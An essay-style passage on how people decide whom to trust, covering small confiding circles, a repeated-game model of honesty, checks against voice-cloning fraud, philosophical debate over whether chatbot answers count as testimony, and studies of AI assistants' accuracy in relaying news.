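Most surveys that use some version of the question find a small number. European researchers allow up to seven names, and men give an average of 2.4 and women 2.8, according to *Social ties in old age*. *Boundaries, Structure, and Turnover* (Compernolle and Goldman, 2024) compares two studies in which older Americans name three or four people.

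### Confiding in people one is not close to

In *Weak ties and the core discussion network*, Small (2013) surveyed 2,000 Americans online, asking separately about their discussion partners and the people who were important to them. On average, they listed 1.7 discussion partners and 4.2 important people. About 45% of the discussion partners were people the respondent did not consider important, such as doctors, co-workers and clergy. Nearly everyone in this dispute had assumed that the people named as discussion partners were those closest to the respondent.

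Small also asked some respondents why they had chosen the person with whom they last discussed something important. In 45% of cases, they chose someone who was good to talk to about anything. In about 20%, they chose someone who knew the subject, and in 15%, someone who was available. Of the people chosen for their knowledge or availability, 59% were not important to the respondent. Small cites a study of a hair salon where elderly women regularly talked about losing their hair to cancer treatment with other customers they otherwise hardly knew.

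*The Avoidance of Strong Ties* (2024) reports that Americans with a personal difficulty are as likely to avoid close friends and family as to talk to them. Whom they avoid depends on the topic. A man might discuss his debts with his sister but not his wife, and an illness with his wife but not his sister.

These findings are evidence against a fixed circle whose members a person consults about everything. But they are about confiding, and a person can confide in a hairdresser without believing much of what she says. The most common reason in Small's survey, that someone is good to talk to about anything, also suggests a stable core of confidants. A more realistic trusted circle has perhaps two or three such people at its centre and a changing set of others whom the person believes on one subject each. New sources could join this outer group fairly easily, since people will consult them if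 they are knowledgeable and available. An AI assistant is available at any hour, and some people already confide in one.

### What keeps a circle honest

Friends usually tell each other the truth because they care about each other and would feel bad about lying. Self-interest helps too, and the theory of repeated games, a branch of economics, gives a simple condition for when self-interest alone is enough.

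Suppose an advisor could gain an amount g from a single lie. For instance, a friend might recommend a bad builder because he pays her a commission. Let v be what the friendship is worth to her each month. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to next month's benefits compared with this month's. It is lower if she is impatient or the friendship is likely to end soon anyway. Let d be the chance that the listener discovers the lie and ends the friendship for good.

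If she stays honest, the future of the friendship is worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

A lie puts all of this at risk with probability d, so honesty pays as long as

g ≤ d · δv / (1 − δ)

The same condition decides whether it would pay to lie every month, because she faces the same choice each time.

In an invented example, let v = 1, δ = 0.9 and g = 2. The future of the friendship is worth 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and she gains 2 from a lie, so she does better to lie only if the chance of discovery is below 2/9, or about 22%. If the chance is 50%, she loses 4.5 on average by lying. If it is 10%, she loses only 0.9.

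Recordings affect d, so losing them can weaken ties between people as well as trust in video. But a fall as steep as the one from 0.5 to 0.1 would be unusual between friends, because most of their lies come out in other ways, such as when the builder's wall falls down or somebody else was at the party. The danger is greater for claims about events that few people saw, like the conversation in the car park.

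A valuable friendship can still deter lies after a large drop in d. If v is 5 instead of 1, the future is worth 45, and even a 10% chance of discovery makes the expected loss from a lie 4.5. Few relationships are worth that much to both sides, which is one good reason to rely on a small circle. A small circle doesn't guarantee honesty, because the people closest to us may also have the most to gain from a lie. The condition is harder to meet when someone is about to leave. For a colleague in his last weeks at a firm, δ might be 0.5, so the future is worth only 1, and even a 50% chance of discovery won't deter a lie that gains him 2.

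Shared acquaintances give a friend more to lose by lying. Suppose that the friend, if caught, would also lose two other friendships of equal value because the victim would tell those friends. She now has 27 to lose instead of 9, and at d = 0.1 her expected loss from lying is 2.7, so she is again better off being honest. Gossip can therefore make up for some of the lost recordings, provided that it is mostly true and the other friends don't take the liar's side.

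Fakes can do further damage by getting honest people blamed. If an honest friend has a chance f each month of losing the friendship over a fabricated recording, honesty is worth less to her, and the condition becomes

g ≤ (d − f) · δv / (1 − δ(1 − f))

With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.36 / 0.19, or about 1.9. The lie that gains her 2 is now worth telling, even though liars are just as likely as before to lose the friendship. A 10% monthly chance of being framed is far more than most friends will ever face, but a local politician or a teacher in a bitter dispute might come closer to it.

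All of this is about lies. A friend with every reason to be honest may still be wrong.

### How accurate friends are

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that communication would not have lasted if it had usually harmed listeners, so humans must have evolved ways of guarding against being misled. In their account, listeners judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning (vigilance towards the source) and compare the claim with what they already believe (vigilance towards the content). They thought this vigilance goes together with trust, just as people on a crowded street trust each other not to collide but still pay some attention to everyone nearby and react if someone swerves.

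The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objected that vigilance can't do much to make testimony reliable, because people are poor at spotting lies. He thought testimony was reliable mainly because speakers are mostly honest. Sperber replied that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. The repeated-dealings condition gives Sperber some support. A listener who can't spot a lie when it is told may still discover it a month later, and that is enough to make d high. But his reply works best for people who will meet again and whose claims are eventually tested against the facts.

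Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. He used rumours as a test. In several studies he cites, workplace rumours about matters such as who would lose their job or where an office would move were right more than 80% of the time. Employees care about the answer, can ask around, and remember who got it wrong last time. False rumours spread more easily when they concern distant events and believing them has no practical consequences. By this reasoning, a friend should be a good source on redundancies at her own firm and a poor one on a war overseas.

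Friends also tend to make the same mistakes. McPherson and colleagues found that most people's confidants resemble them and know one another, and they note that such tightly connected groups provide fewer independent sources of information. The odds rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose a listener gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, and three friends each confirm it with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the friends found out separately, the combined ratio is 27 and the probability rises from 20% to 87%. If all three heard it from the same cousin, or got it from the same AI assistant, the combined ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to 43%. The listener can't tell the two cases apart unless she asks each friend how they know.

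A circle can't easily be both as honest and as informative as possible. Friends who all know each other can punish a liar by telling the others, but they also pass on each other's mistakes. Judging a claim by its content doesn't help much, because a falsehood that fits the group's shared beliefs will sound plausible to every member.

The other weakness of a small circle is its limited expertise. Few people have a friend who understands both pensions and skin cancer, let alone how to detect deepfakes. People partly make up for this by going outside the circle, as Small's respondents did when they chose somebody for their knowledge of the subject. The resident's friend is an excellent source on what she heard in the car park, but she is probably no better than anybody else at judging whether the clip shows signs of editing.

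### Whether circles are narrowing

The most widely quoted evidence that people are retreating into their own circles comes from Edelman (2026), which surveyed nearly 34,000 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025 for its Trust Barometer. Seven in ten were hesitant or unwilling to trust someone who differed from them in values, background, information sources or approach to social issues. More people said recent events had increased their trust in their neighbours, family and friends than said they had reduced it, a net gain of 11 points. Trust in national government leaders had a net loss of 16 points, and trust in major news organisations a net loss of 11.

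Edelman is a public relations firm that advises large companies, and its report concludes that employers are best placed to rebuild trust, with chief executives in the lead. That is a reason to look for other data, though it doesn't make Edelman's numbers wrong. "Hesitant or unwilling" also covers everything from mild caution to outright refusal. And asking people how their trust has changed gives weaker evidence than asking the same question about trust every year.

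In Marquette Law School Poll's *Adults born before 1960 are the most trustful of other people* (2026), 54% of American adults said that most people can be trusted. That figure has stayed between 51% and 55% since 2021, yet 82% believed that Americans' trust in one another was shrinking. Trust was much higher among those born before 1960 (77%) than among those born in the 2000s (35%), although the youngest group's figure was up from 23% in 2021.

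The poll supports the idea that trust depends on closeness. Of those polled, 92% trusted their immediate family a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 79% for people they work with, 64% for casual acquaintances and 34% for a stranger who strikes up a conversation. The repeated-dealings condition would predict this pattern, but a single survey can't show that the drop from family to strangers has become steeper over time.

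Surveys disagree about whether people have fewer friends than they used to. About two in ten American adults now have no close friends outside their family, compared with 3% in 1990, according to a survey reported by Fortune (2025). But Thompson's *Friendships Are Not in Decline Among Americans* (2024) describes research in which only 2% were friendless and the average was four or five friends, about the same as in studies going back to 1970. Using a question modelled on the General Social Survey's, PRRI's *Mapping Americans’ Core Friendship Networks* found an increase from 3.4 names in 2013 to 4.2. Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025) describes a study combining 30 surveys from Europe and the United States, in which the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. Science in Poland notes that sociologists have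 questioned that rise, and the history of the 2004 survey is a good reason to be cautious about any change this large. People's answers depend on whether they are asked about "close friends", "friends" or "people with whom you discuss important matters", on who asks, and on how many names they may give.

There is better evidence that circles are becoming more alike in politics. *Political breakups* (Güngör and Ditto, 2026) found that, as of April 2025, 37% of Americans had lost a relationship over political differences, most often with a friend, and that such breakups seem to have become more common. Each breakup removes a person who might have disagreed, so a circle can become worse at catching its own errors even if it stays the same size.

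### Confirming who is speaking

A stranger who phones to sell something comes last on Marquette's list, trusted by 6%. Voice-cloning software lets such a stranger sound like a member of the family. It imitates a person's voice from a short sample, sometimes a few seconds long, which a fraudster can take from a video on social media. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time.

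Suppose a mother gets a call, apparently from her son, begging for money after a car crash. Before considering the voice, she thinks the call is as likely to be fraudulent as real. Her son would sound like himself 99% of the time. If an impostor could sound like him only 1% of the time, recognising the voice should make her 99% sure it was her son. If cloning lets impostors sound like him 90% of the time, a real call is only 1.1 times as likely as a fake one to sound like him, so she should be only about 52% sure.

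Now suppose the family has agreed on a secret word, as the FBI began recommending in 2024. Suppose also that the son would remember it 90% of the time, even in a panic, and that an impostor would know it 1% of the time. If the caller gives the word, the odds become 1.1 × 90 = 99 to 1, and the probability that it is her son returns to 99%. If the caller can't, it falls to about 10%, but she should still try to reach him another way. The word loses its value if the family has ever written it in a chat that someone else can read.

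Calling back is often easier. Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the screen, but if the mother hangs up and dials the number she already has for her son, she will normally reach his real phone. Asking about something only the two of them know can also work. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded just like the chief executive. When the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up. The same year an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues he saw were deepfakes. Many firms now require a second person to approve large payments through a separate channel, so that employees don't rely on a familiar face or voice alone.

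People can use these checks and still trust their families. The mother asks for the secret word to find out who is speaking, and once she is sure it is her son, she may believe everything he says about the crash. But the checks favour people who already know each other. The resident can ring the friend back and ask again what she heard in the car park. If a stranger leaves a voice message claiming to have been there too, the resident has no shared memory to ask about and no number known to be the stranger's.

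## Whether an AI's answer counts as testimony

A stranger's voice message is hard to check, but if a real person left it, someone has made a claim and may have to answer for it. When an AI assistant replies that a councillor's video is probably genuine, it is less clear that anyone has made a claim. If no one has, the reply is not testimony, and people's reasons for believing one another may not apply to it.

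In a simpler case, a father wants to know how much of a children's medicine to give his daughter, and a pharmacist tells him 5 ml. At home he weighs her on a dosing scale, an imaginary device that displays a dose much as a thermometer displays a temperature, and it shows the number 5. He also asks a chatbot, which replies that the right dose is 5 ml. All three answers are correct. The dispute is about whether he has the same kind of reason to believe each of them.

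### The standard argument

Most philosophers of testimony hold that only persons can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to the assumptions that a testifier has intentions, that others can assess it as a rational and responsible agent, and that it is something a hearer can trust and not merely rely on. Leaving trust aside, the argument runs as follows:

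1. A testifier must intend to convey information.
2. A testifier must be answerable for what it says.
3. AI systems have no intentions.
4. AI systems are not answerable for what they say.
5. So an AI system's answers are not testimony.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough to reach the conclusion, and so are premises 2 and 4. Anyone who thinks chatbots testify therefore has to reject at least one premise from each pair.

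### Whether a testifier needs intentions

Diaries are an awkward case for the claim that testifiers must intend to inform someone. Sylvia Plath's diaries came out after her death, and she had no direct intention that anyone should read them, yet readers can learn about her life from her word. Jennifer Lackey, whose definition Freiman quotes, allows for this with a two-part test. A speaker S testifies that p, through an act of communication a, if and only if, at least partly because of a's communicable content, either

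(1) S reasonably intends to convey the information that p, or

(2) hearers reasonably take a as conveying the information that p.

The pharmacist meets both conditions. The chatbot seems to meet (2), since the father can reasonably take its reply as information about the dose. But Lackey also restricts testimony to persons, because they have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives". Her use of "person" includes non-human animals but not devices.

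There is a reason for the restriction. Without it, the dosing scale might also count as testifying, since the father reasonably takes its display as conveying the dose, and few people want to say that a scale tells anyone anything. But an intention to inform cannot separate Plath from the scale, because she wrote her diary without one. One could point instead to her motives, which might have led her to shade the truth even in private. A scale has no motives, but the difference from a chatbot is smaller, because its developers have motives and shape its answers.

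Elizabeth Fricker defines testimony more strictly. She calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a live person making statements but are not. Yet she grants that a passenger who discovers this keeps her reason for believing what she heard. So even if the chatbot's reply is not testimony, the father may still be right to believe it. The comparison is limited, though, because a person wrote the announcement and nobody wrote the chatbot's sentence about 5 ml.

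Most writers on the subject accept that AI systems lack intentions, at least for now. *The Value of Testimonial-Based Beliefs in the Face of AI-Generated Quasi-Testimony* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) revives an argument for this that Bernard Williams made in 1973. People can say the opposite of what they believe without malfunctioning. If a machine did so, Williams thought, it would be "merely a case of breakdown", so machines cannot be insincere and do not really assert anything. This fits the dosing scale better than it fits a chatbot, which will argue for a false claim on request while working as its developers intended. But arguing for a false claim on request isn't the same as wanting to mislead, so the chatbot's behavior doesn't show that it has intentions.

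### Whether a testifier must be answerable

People are normally responsible for the truth of what they tell others. Sanford Goldberg, quoted by Freiman, observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, "but not the computer itself".

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) turn this into a test for assertion, which is roughly putting a claim forward as true. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. One tuned further for correctness may meet it, but still cannot be sanctioned. Developers do retrain models that give bad answers, but anyone who counts this as a sanction would have to show how it differs from recalibrating a scale, which is not punishment.

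Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot be responsible because people hold someone responsible only if they can imagine that person feeling remorse. People tell remorse from mere irritation by faces, voices and bodies, which machines lack. They concede that this account is controversial, but say their case needs only the widely shared conclusion that machines are not moral agents. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond bullshit* that chatbots lack the agency a serious apology requires, although chatbots readily produce apologies.

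It is harder to show that every testifier must be answerable. A four-year-old who says her brother has swallowed some tablets is surely telling her parents something, although they would not hold her fully responsible if she were wrong. Defenders of the premise can reply that her parents are already teaching her to answer for what she says. They would then require only that a testifier be the kind of being others can hold to account to some degree, and chatbots still fail that weaker test.

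The standard argument therefore holds, but its conclusion is narrower than it sounds. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues that AI systems cannot assert, because asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in a particular way, but it adds that they may still pass on knowledge in some other way.

### The assurance view

Some philosophers think testimony is valuable because the speaker is answerable for it. On the assurance view, which Richard Moran defends in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and this makes her words a reason to believe it. An open reference book on a pharmacist's counter might give a father evidence about a dose. If the pharmacist tells him the dose, she also gives him her word, and he believes her as well as the statement.

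*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) defines sincere telling as follows: S sincerely tells A that p if and only if A recognises that S, in asserting p, intends A to gain a prima facie entitlement to believe p through that very recognition. The pharmacist offers the father a right to believe her, and he gains it just by understanding that she is offering it. The right is "prima facie" because it can lapse, for instance if he learns that she misread the label.

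Hinchman supports this by looking at how a telling can go wrong. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he doesn't treat her telling him as a reason to believe it. She may feel slighted, unless he doubts only her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. She would have no such complaint if he had merely overheard her telling someone else. If he does believe her and someone then challenges him about the time, he can demand that she back up what she told him.

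When the father ignores the chatbot, by contrast, he slights nobody. He can ask it for reasons and will probably get some, but it does not owe them to him. On the assurance view, the chatbot does not give him the kind of assurance the pharmacist does. An article in The Conversation uses the same view to argue that ChatGPT would have to be capable of taking responsibility before anyone could trust it as a speaker. It adds that a speaker who merely guesses correctly still lets the listener down, because the speaker's guarantee was empty.

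Liars give assurances too, so it isn't obvious how an assurance can make a claim more likely to be true. Moran allows that background conditions determine whether the reason a speaker gives is a good one. His critics go further and treat the assurance itself as ordinary evidence. The pharmacist could lose her job over a wrong dose, so her willingness to commit herself makes 5 ml more likely to be right, just as a friend's stake in a friendship makes her more likely to be honest. If the critics are right, the father can compare the pharmacist's word with a chatbot's test results by using likelihood ratios, whereas on Moran's view no amount of test results could give him the kind of reason her assurance does. The critics seem to explain better why her answer is probably correct, but the assurance view seems to explain better why he could complain to her if it were wrong.

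### Who gives the assurance when an AI answers

If the chatbot cannot give an assurance, its developer might, but no employee saw the father's question or the reply, and developers commonly warn users to check important answers. A company that publishes accuracy figures does vouch that its system gets such questions right a certain proportion of the time. That is testimony about the chatbot, and the father has to draw his own conclusion about the dose. The maker of the scale vouches in the same way for a much narrower claim. Freiman adds that so many people contribute to such a system that it may be impossible to say which of them should answer for a falsehood, a difficulty Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands.

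That leaves the possibility that nobody gives the assurance. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap, and argue that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for them. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. Its squawk is a good sign that something red is nearby, but the parrot has made no claim. A person who calls a thing red is committed to its being coloured and not green, and others can hold her to those commitments.

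A person can vouch for a machine without understanding how it works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has seen it prove reliable over time. If the pharmacist has checked the chatbot's dosage answers for a year and tells the father to follow them, the father again has a person's word to rely on. Sparrow and Flenady warn that this can be unfair to the person responsible, because an employer might hold staff accountable for outputs they had no way to check.

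"Worthless" is too strong, as the parrot example shows. If the father had compared two hundred of the chatbot's answers with the leaflets in medicine boxes and found them all correct, he would have good evidence for the next one even if nobody vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that he would then be responsible for believing it. That seems right, but it concerns who is to blame if he is wrong, and he would still have had good evidence.

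Butlin and Viebahn note that people can also use AI systems to generate proxy assertions on their behalf. If a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about doses, the pharmacy itself is plausibly telling them the dose, much as it would through a printed notice.

### Reading a chatbot like a thermometer

If nobody is speaking when the chatbot answers, perhaps the father should treat it as he treats the scale. Philosophers call a belief formed this way instrument-based, and Goldberg and others distinguish it sharply from belief based on testimony. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) sets out Ernest Sosa's conditions for justifying such a belief. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming that it is, such as repeated good results or another person's recommendation. The father could test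 his scale with a bag of sugar or rely on the manufacturer's claim that it is accurate.

Freiman objects that theories of instruments deal with signs, like the height of a column of mercury, and don't cover sentences. The difference matters in practice. The scale measures only weight, and if it is right at 10 kg and at 20 kg, the father can expect it to be right at 15 kg. The chatbot will answer questions about any medicine, and a correct answer about one is weaker evidence that it will be right about the next. Its replies to the same question also vary, which would be alarming in a scale.

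### AI-testimony and quasi-testimony

Freiman's solution is a separate category. A person S gains knowledge that p from a chatbot C by AI-testimony if

(i) C produces an output that states p, or from which S can infer p;

(ii) an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;

(iii) S perceives the output in much the way that S would perceive testimony that p from another human; and

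(iv) p is true.

The chatbot's reply about the dose counts as AI testimony. The scale's display does not, because reading it is nothing like hearing from a person. A defibrillator's recorded instruction does not count either, because no AI generated the words, and a phone that reads out a text from one's brother only relays the brother's testimony. Freiman does not attribute intentions or responsibility to the chatbot, and looks for them in the people and institutions behind it.

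A chatbot that picked 5 ml at random would meet all four of the definition's conditions as worded, but nobody would say that the father then knew the dose. The definition needs a condition about reliability, and how human the reply seems cannot replace it.

Bell's (2026) master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, raises a different objection. In Bell's example, a student uses language models to generate several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union, then picks one and hands it in. Her professor realizes what she did but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. The professor seems to have learned from AI, yet the case may not meet the definition because a human chose the text. Bell also argues more broadly that a new name does little to settle when people should believe such outputs.

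An earlier term, quasi-testimony, covers machine speech that resembles testimony but lacks some of its essential features, such as a speaker whom others can sanction. Álvarez and Espinosa think that even this term puts machine speech too close to testimony, which makes sense only within human social norms. They don't deny that chatbots can be useful, and open with a boy in chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and got an accurate diagnosis. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also rejects quasi-testimony, but defends AI testimony and argues that a halfway category is unnecessary.

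### Chatbots as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a more radical claim, that the chatbot's sentence has no literal meaning. Philosophers of language disagree about whether words get their meaning from the right causal links to things in the world, from speakers' intentions, or from speakers' following conventions that they could have broken. Mallory argues that chatbot outputs are meaningless on all these theories. Yet people plainly learn things from them. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has gained some knowledge.

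His explanation is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. Such games can teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and the listener learns where the town is. In the same way, the father imagines that someone has told him the dose, and he forms a belief about actual medicine.

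In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought her reaction was delusional. Mallory replies that it would be irrational to believe both that ELIZA was a mere program and that it was an intelligent agent, but perfectly rational to believe the first and imagine the second.

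This is a kinder and more plausible reading of the secretary, but it fits the father less well. He may not feel that he is pretending when he reads "5 ml" and reaches for the spoon. Mallory could answer that the pretence concerns only the speaker, and that the father is serious about the dose. But the pretence doesn't make 5 ml the right amount. To decide whether to give that dose, the father needs to know how well such outputs match the facts, and Mallory himself compares chatbots with scientific instruments on this point.

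### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by the user's attitude rather than by what the source is. Someone who takes an output at face value regards its source as a testifier, while someone who works out a different belief from it regards the source as an instrument. Instruments need to be stable more than they need to be correct. If a clock is always ten minutes fast, its owner can still tell the time from it. ChatGPT tended to translate the philosophical term "defeat" with the ordinary Japanese word for losing, and a translator who knew this could swap in the right word. Similarly, if the father knew that the chatbot always assumed a syrup twice as strong as his, he could double its figure.

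People sometimes treat human speakers like this too. In one anecdote, a shoeshine boy told the investor Joseph Kennedy that he could make money on shares, and Kennedy concluded that it was time to sell. Treating people this way can be disrespectful. For example, it would be rude to ask a pharmacist the same question ten times in slightly different words to see how her answers varied. Nobody need worry about being rude to a chatbot, and its millions of users can share what they learn about its quirks.

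For answers taken at face value, Iizuka works out how far the user's own judgement can help. Let a be the probability that an answer is true, and b the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then

P(true | believed) = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%, so a discerning user can get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. But a b of 0.9 would suit a pharmacist better than the father, who would notice a dose of half a litre but can't tell whether 5 ml or 7.5 ml is right. If his b is 0.55, only about 65% of the answers he believes will be true. Raising a to 0.95 brings that up to 96%, so the accuracy of his beliefs depends almost entirely on the quality of the chatbot. Iizuka also doubts whether judgement that people have developed with human speakers will work on machines,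 especially if users start treating the machine as a person.

Bell would let philosophers reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, unless some difference between the two affects the question at hand. Suppose one chatbot answers 5 ml and another 7.5 ml. If two pharmacists disagreed like this, the father would look at their track records, possible bias and what other pharmacists said. These bear on who is likely to be right, and they have counterparts in chatbots, though agreement among chatbots that share training data should count for less. Bell's method can therefore help the father choose between the two answers, but it can't help him decide whether anyone has wronged him, because sincerity and resentment have no such counterparts.

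### What the father may believe and whom he may blame

In practice, the father's main question is whether he may believe the chatbot straight away. Non-reductionists let hearers accept testimony by default, so for them much depends on whether the reply is testimony. If it isn't, he has no more right to assume it is accurate than he would with the display of an untested scale. Reductionists want evidence of reliability either way, so they can leave the definition open. The philosopher Adam Carter, whose talk Iizuka reports, has argued that users may believe ChatGPT straight away because they can filter what it tells them. That is reasonable when the user knows something about the subject or a mistake would do little harm, but it is a poor policy for a child's medicine, whichever definition of testimony is correct.

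Blame matches the definitions more closely. If the pharmacist's answer of 5 ml had been wrong, the father could reproach her for misleading him. If the scale had been wrong, he could complain to the manufacturer about a faulty product, unless he had ignored the instructions. He might have a similar complaint against the chatbot's developer if the system did worse than the developer had led users to expect. If the developer had said the system could make mistakes, one wrong answer would be a weaker basis for complaint, and he might bear much of the blame for not checking.

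Few users are likely to work any of this out before they ask. *The Inconsistency Critique* points out that people argue with chatbots, get frustrated by evasive replies and cite their answers to others, much as they would with a human informant. It adds that developers encourage this by building systems that write in the first person and admit mistakes. The evidence is mostly everyday observation, and the essay allows that researchers and other careful users may treat outputs as data to verify. But the father will probably accept the chatbot's answer of 5 ml much as he accepted the pharmacist's.

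Once he tells his wife that the dose is 5 ml, he has certainly given testimony. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on an online forum, argues that people have to hear one another's statements as assertions because most of what they tell each other is hard to check independently. In the councillor's town, a resident who tells the neighbours that the video is genuine, based only on the assistant's reply, has likewise made the claim personally, and the neighbours can hold the resident to it.

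## What an AI advisor can know as a witness, an expert or a go-between

If the resident tells the neighbours that the video is genuine, one of them is bound to ask how the resident knows. People usually answer by presenting themselves, or whoever told them, as a witness, an expert or a go-between. A witness reports what they perceived. An expert uses their knowledge or skill to answer a question, and need not have been present at the events. A go-between passes on what somebody else said. One person can play all three roles within a few minutes. For example, a doctor is a witness to the colour of a rash, an expert on its cause, and a go-between when she tells the patient what a clinical trial found.

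In the car-park case, the friend is a witness because she heard the conversation. A neighbour who forwards the clip is a go-between. The AI assistant acts as an expert when it examines the clip and says the clip is probably genuine. If it searches the web and reports that the local paper has called the clip a fake, it is a go-between for the paper. It is not a witness in either case, because it did not hear what the councillor said.

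### Why an assistant is rarely a witness

A witness's report is useful because the event helped to cause it. The friend heard the councillor speak and now repeats what she heard. All of an assistant's information about that conversation comes from text, images or recordings that somebody supplied. If somebody faked them, the assistant has nothing else to compare them with, whereas the friend can notice that the clip contradicts her memory.

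Probability theory gives this point a precise form. Let H be the claim that the councillor offered her vote, M the material that reaches the assistant, and A its answer that she did. If A depends on H only through M, then

P(A | H) / P(A | not-H) ≤ the largest possible value of P(M | H) / P(M | not-H)

The assistant's answer cannot be stronger evidence than the best material it might have received. In the earlier invented case where fakes were easy to make, a video had a likelihood ratio of only 2. If nothing in the file distinguishes a fake from a real recording, an assistant with only the clip to go on can't provide a higher ratio, however capable it is. A resident who has already watched the clip and taken it into account learns nothing more from the assistant's description of it.

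But someone who wasn't at an event can sometimes know more about it than someone who was. A historian who has read forty soldiers' letters may understand a battle better than any of the forty did. An assistant can gather that many reports in seconds, and five independent reports with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 243, compared with 18 for the friend in the shop example. Assistants could therefore be very good sources on public events that many people saw and wrote about. They are little help with a conversation between a few people in a car park, because nearly everything online about it probably goes back to one clip.

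### Agents with access to accounts and sensors

Some AI systems no longer depend entirely on what people choose to tell them. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both in use in 2026, can work through a user's mail and other accounts. If a tenant asks an agent with access to her mail and bank account whether the landlord has replied and whether the rent has gone out, it can check and tell her what it finds. The agent doesn't rely on anyone else's report, so it does much the same job as a witness, whether or not this counts as perception.

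An AI agent can be a witness to only a narrow range of facts. If a landlord emails to say he has mended the boiler, the agent can report directly that the email arrived at three o'clock, but on the state of the boiler it is only a go-between for the landlord. A temperature sensor in the flat would bring the agent closer to being a witness, as long as nobody has tampered with the sensor.

An agent listening through the friend's phone might have heard the councillor's exact words. But the resident would get its report from the friend, who could have edited it, so the resident would have to trust her or look for a signed provenance record. This makes such agents more useful to their own users than to anyone those users want to convince.

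### How accurately assistants pass on the news

A go-between can make a report much weaker evidence with only a few errors. Suppose someone relays the friend's answer in the shop example but reverses it one time in ten. The hearer then hears "closed" 82% of the time if the shop is closed (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) and 14% of the time if it is open (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10). The ratio between these two rates drops from 18 to 5.9, less than a third of what it was.

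*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, working with the BBC, is one of the largest tests of assistants in this role. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. According to Library Learning Space, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The testers used the free consumer versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

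The 20% figure is closer to what most people would call an error rate than the famous 45%, which does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. Still, sourcing matters more for a go-between than for other speakers, because a hearer who doesn't know where a claim came from can't judge whether to believe the original speaker. The judges also worked for organisations with something at stake. Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026), that AI companies were "inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences". The article still relied on the 2025 figures, although assistants had changed a good deal by then. The 2025 study had itself found some improvement since a BBC test published in February 2025.

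A newer test gave better results on harder questions. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Every chatbot corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

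NPR also put the questions to ordinary search engines, so its test helps show whether people would be better off using something other than a chatbot. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links below them. Google fairly objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use, but the resident does have a rare question about a contested event.

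One of the failures shows how a fake recording can mislead a go-between. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

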